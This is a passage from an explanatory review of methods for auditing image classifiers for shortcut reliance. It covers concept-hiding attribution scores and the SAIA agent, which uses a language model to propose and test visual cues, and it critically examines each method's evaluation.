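Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to lower the scores of concepts that the method can't measure reliably. It could also hide a shortcut that works only sometimes. Suppose that hiding one concept lowers the output by 0.5 in a tenth of the images and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.15, which gives a score of 0.33. Another concept with an average effect of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would score 1. The trivial but steady effect ranks higher, so an auditor should also look at the changes in individual images.

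The researchers also applied the method to ten photo-captioning models, for which there was no answer key. Hiding a tie made the captions less masculine for nine models, and hiding a cake made them less feminine for seven. Earlier studies had found similar biases using labelled data.

A person has to name the concepts and check that the method hides the right thing. Covering a smile also covers lipstick and a moustache, so a large effect doesn't show which of them the classifier uses. The method can't handle properties that have no location in the image, such as lighting or the brightness shortcut that Clark and colleagues planted. The paper recommends inspecting the 50 images by hand and removing those that don't show the concept.

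### An agent that proposes the cue

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use a language model to name the cue. Their system, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to investigate an image classifier without attribution maps. It looks at the images with the highest scores, proposes a cue, tests it by generating or editing images, and revises the proposal based on the classifier's scores.

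After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator turns these descriptions into pictures. If the classifier's scores don't separate the two groups well enough, SAIA looks for another explanation. It can run up to ten rounds, which costs about $3, but it usually stops after two to four.

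Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with a known reliance. They didn't train these models on planted cues. Instead, they combined an existing object detector with a program that checks for a particular attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for an image that contains the object, the combined model gives

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

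With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores only 0.08 elsewhere. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it scores 0.4. (The paper describes the discount as multiplication by $\alpha$, but it also states that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance, which requires $1-\alpha$.)

This design avoids the usual doubt about whether a trained model learned the planted cue. The attributes included colour, material, background, and the age or sex of a person using the object. Some detectors were deliberately unusual, such as one that responds more strongly to aprons when men wear them.

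The researchers measured how often SAIA's description correctly predicted whether the model would give a new image a high or low score. These predictions improved over the rounds and were better than those of three alternatives that didn't revise their conclusions. They were less accurate for $\alpha = 0.5$ and for the unusual attributes. But SAIA uses almost the same measure to decide when to stop, so some improvement over the rounds is expected.

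In a second, more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged whether SAIA's description of a model's reliance or one from an alternative method was closer in meaning to the true description. For the strong reliance, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, where no preference would give 50%. The advantage is real but much smaller than one might expect from a system that runs its own experiments. The figures also don't show how often SAIA's description was right, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong.

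Another ten models relied on two attributes each. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models that required both (for example, a wooden bench on a beach), but in only one of the five for which either was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped looking after finding the first. An auditor could also miss a second shortcut by assuming that the first is the only one.

Every model in the benchmark had a planted reliance, and SAIA was instructed to find biases in the classifier, so the benchmark cannot measure how often SAIA reports a reliance that isn't there. This makes it hard to know how far to trust SAIA's findings on ordinary models, such as its report that CLIP, an image and text model, recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. SAIA did test that report on generated pictures, which is better evidence than a plausible guess.

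The instructions also listed the kinds of bias to consider. Their example, a preference for surfboards on beaches, is close to some of the planted cues. A particular hospital's tag might be harder to discover, because the agent would have to think of it and the image generator would have to draw it accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SAIA depends on the quality of the generated images and may struggle with rare concepts.

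The user has to decide whether a reliance is harmful. SAIA also found that an object detector for self-driving cars gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk. The cue is informative because people cross there more often, but a car also has to recognise people who step into the road elsewhere.
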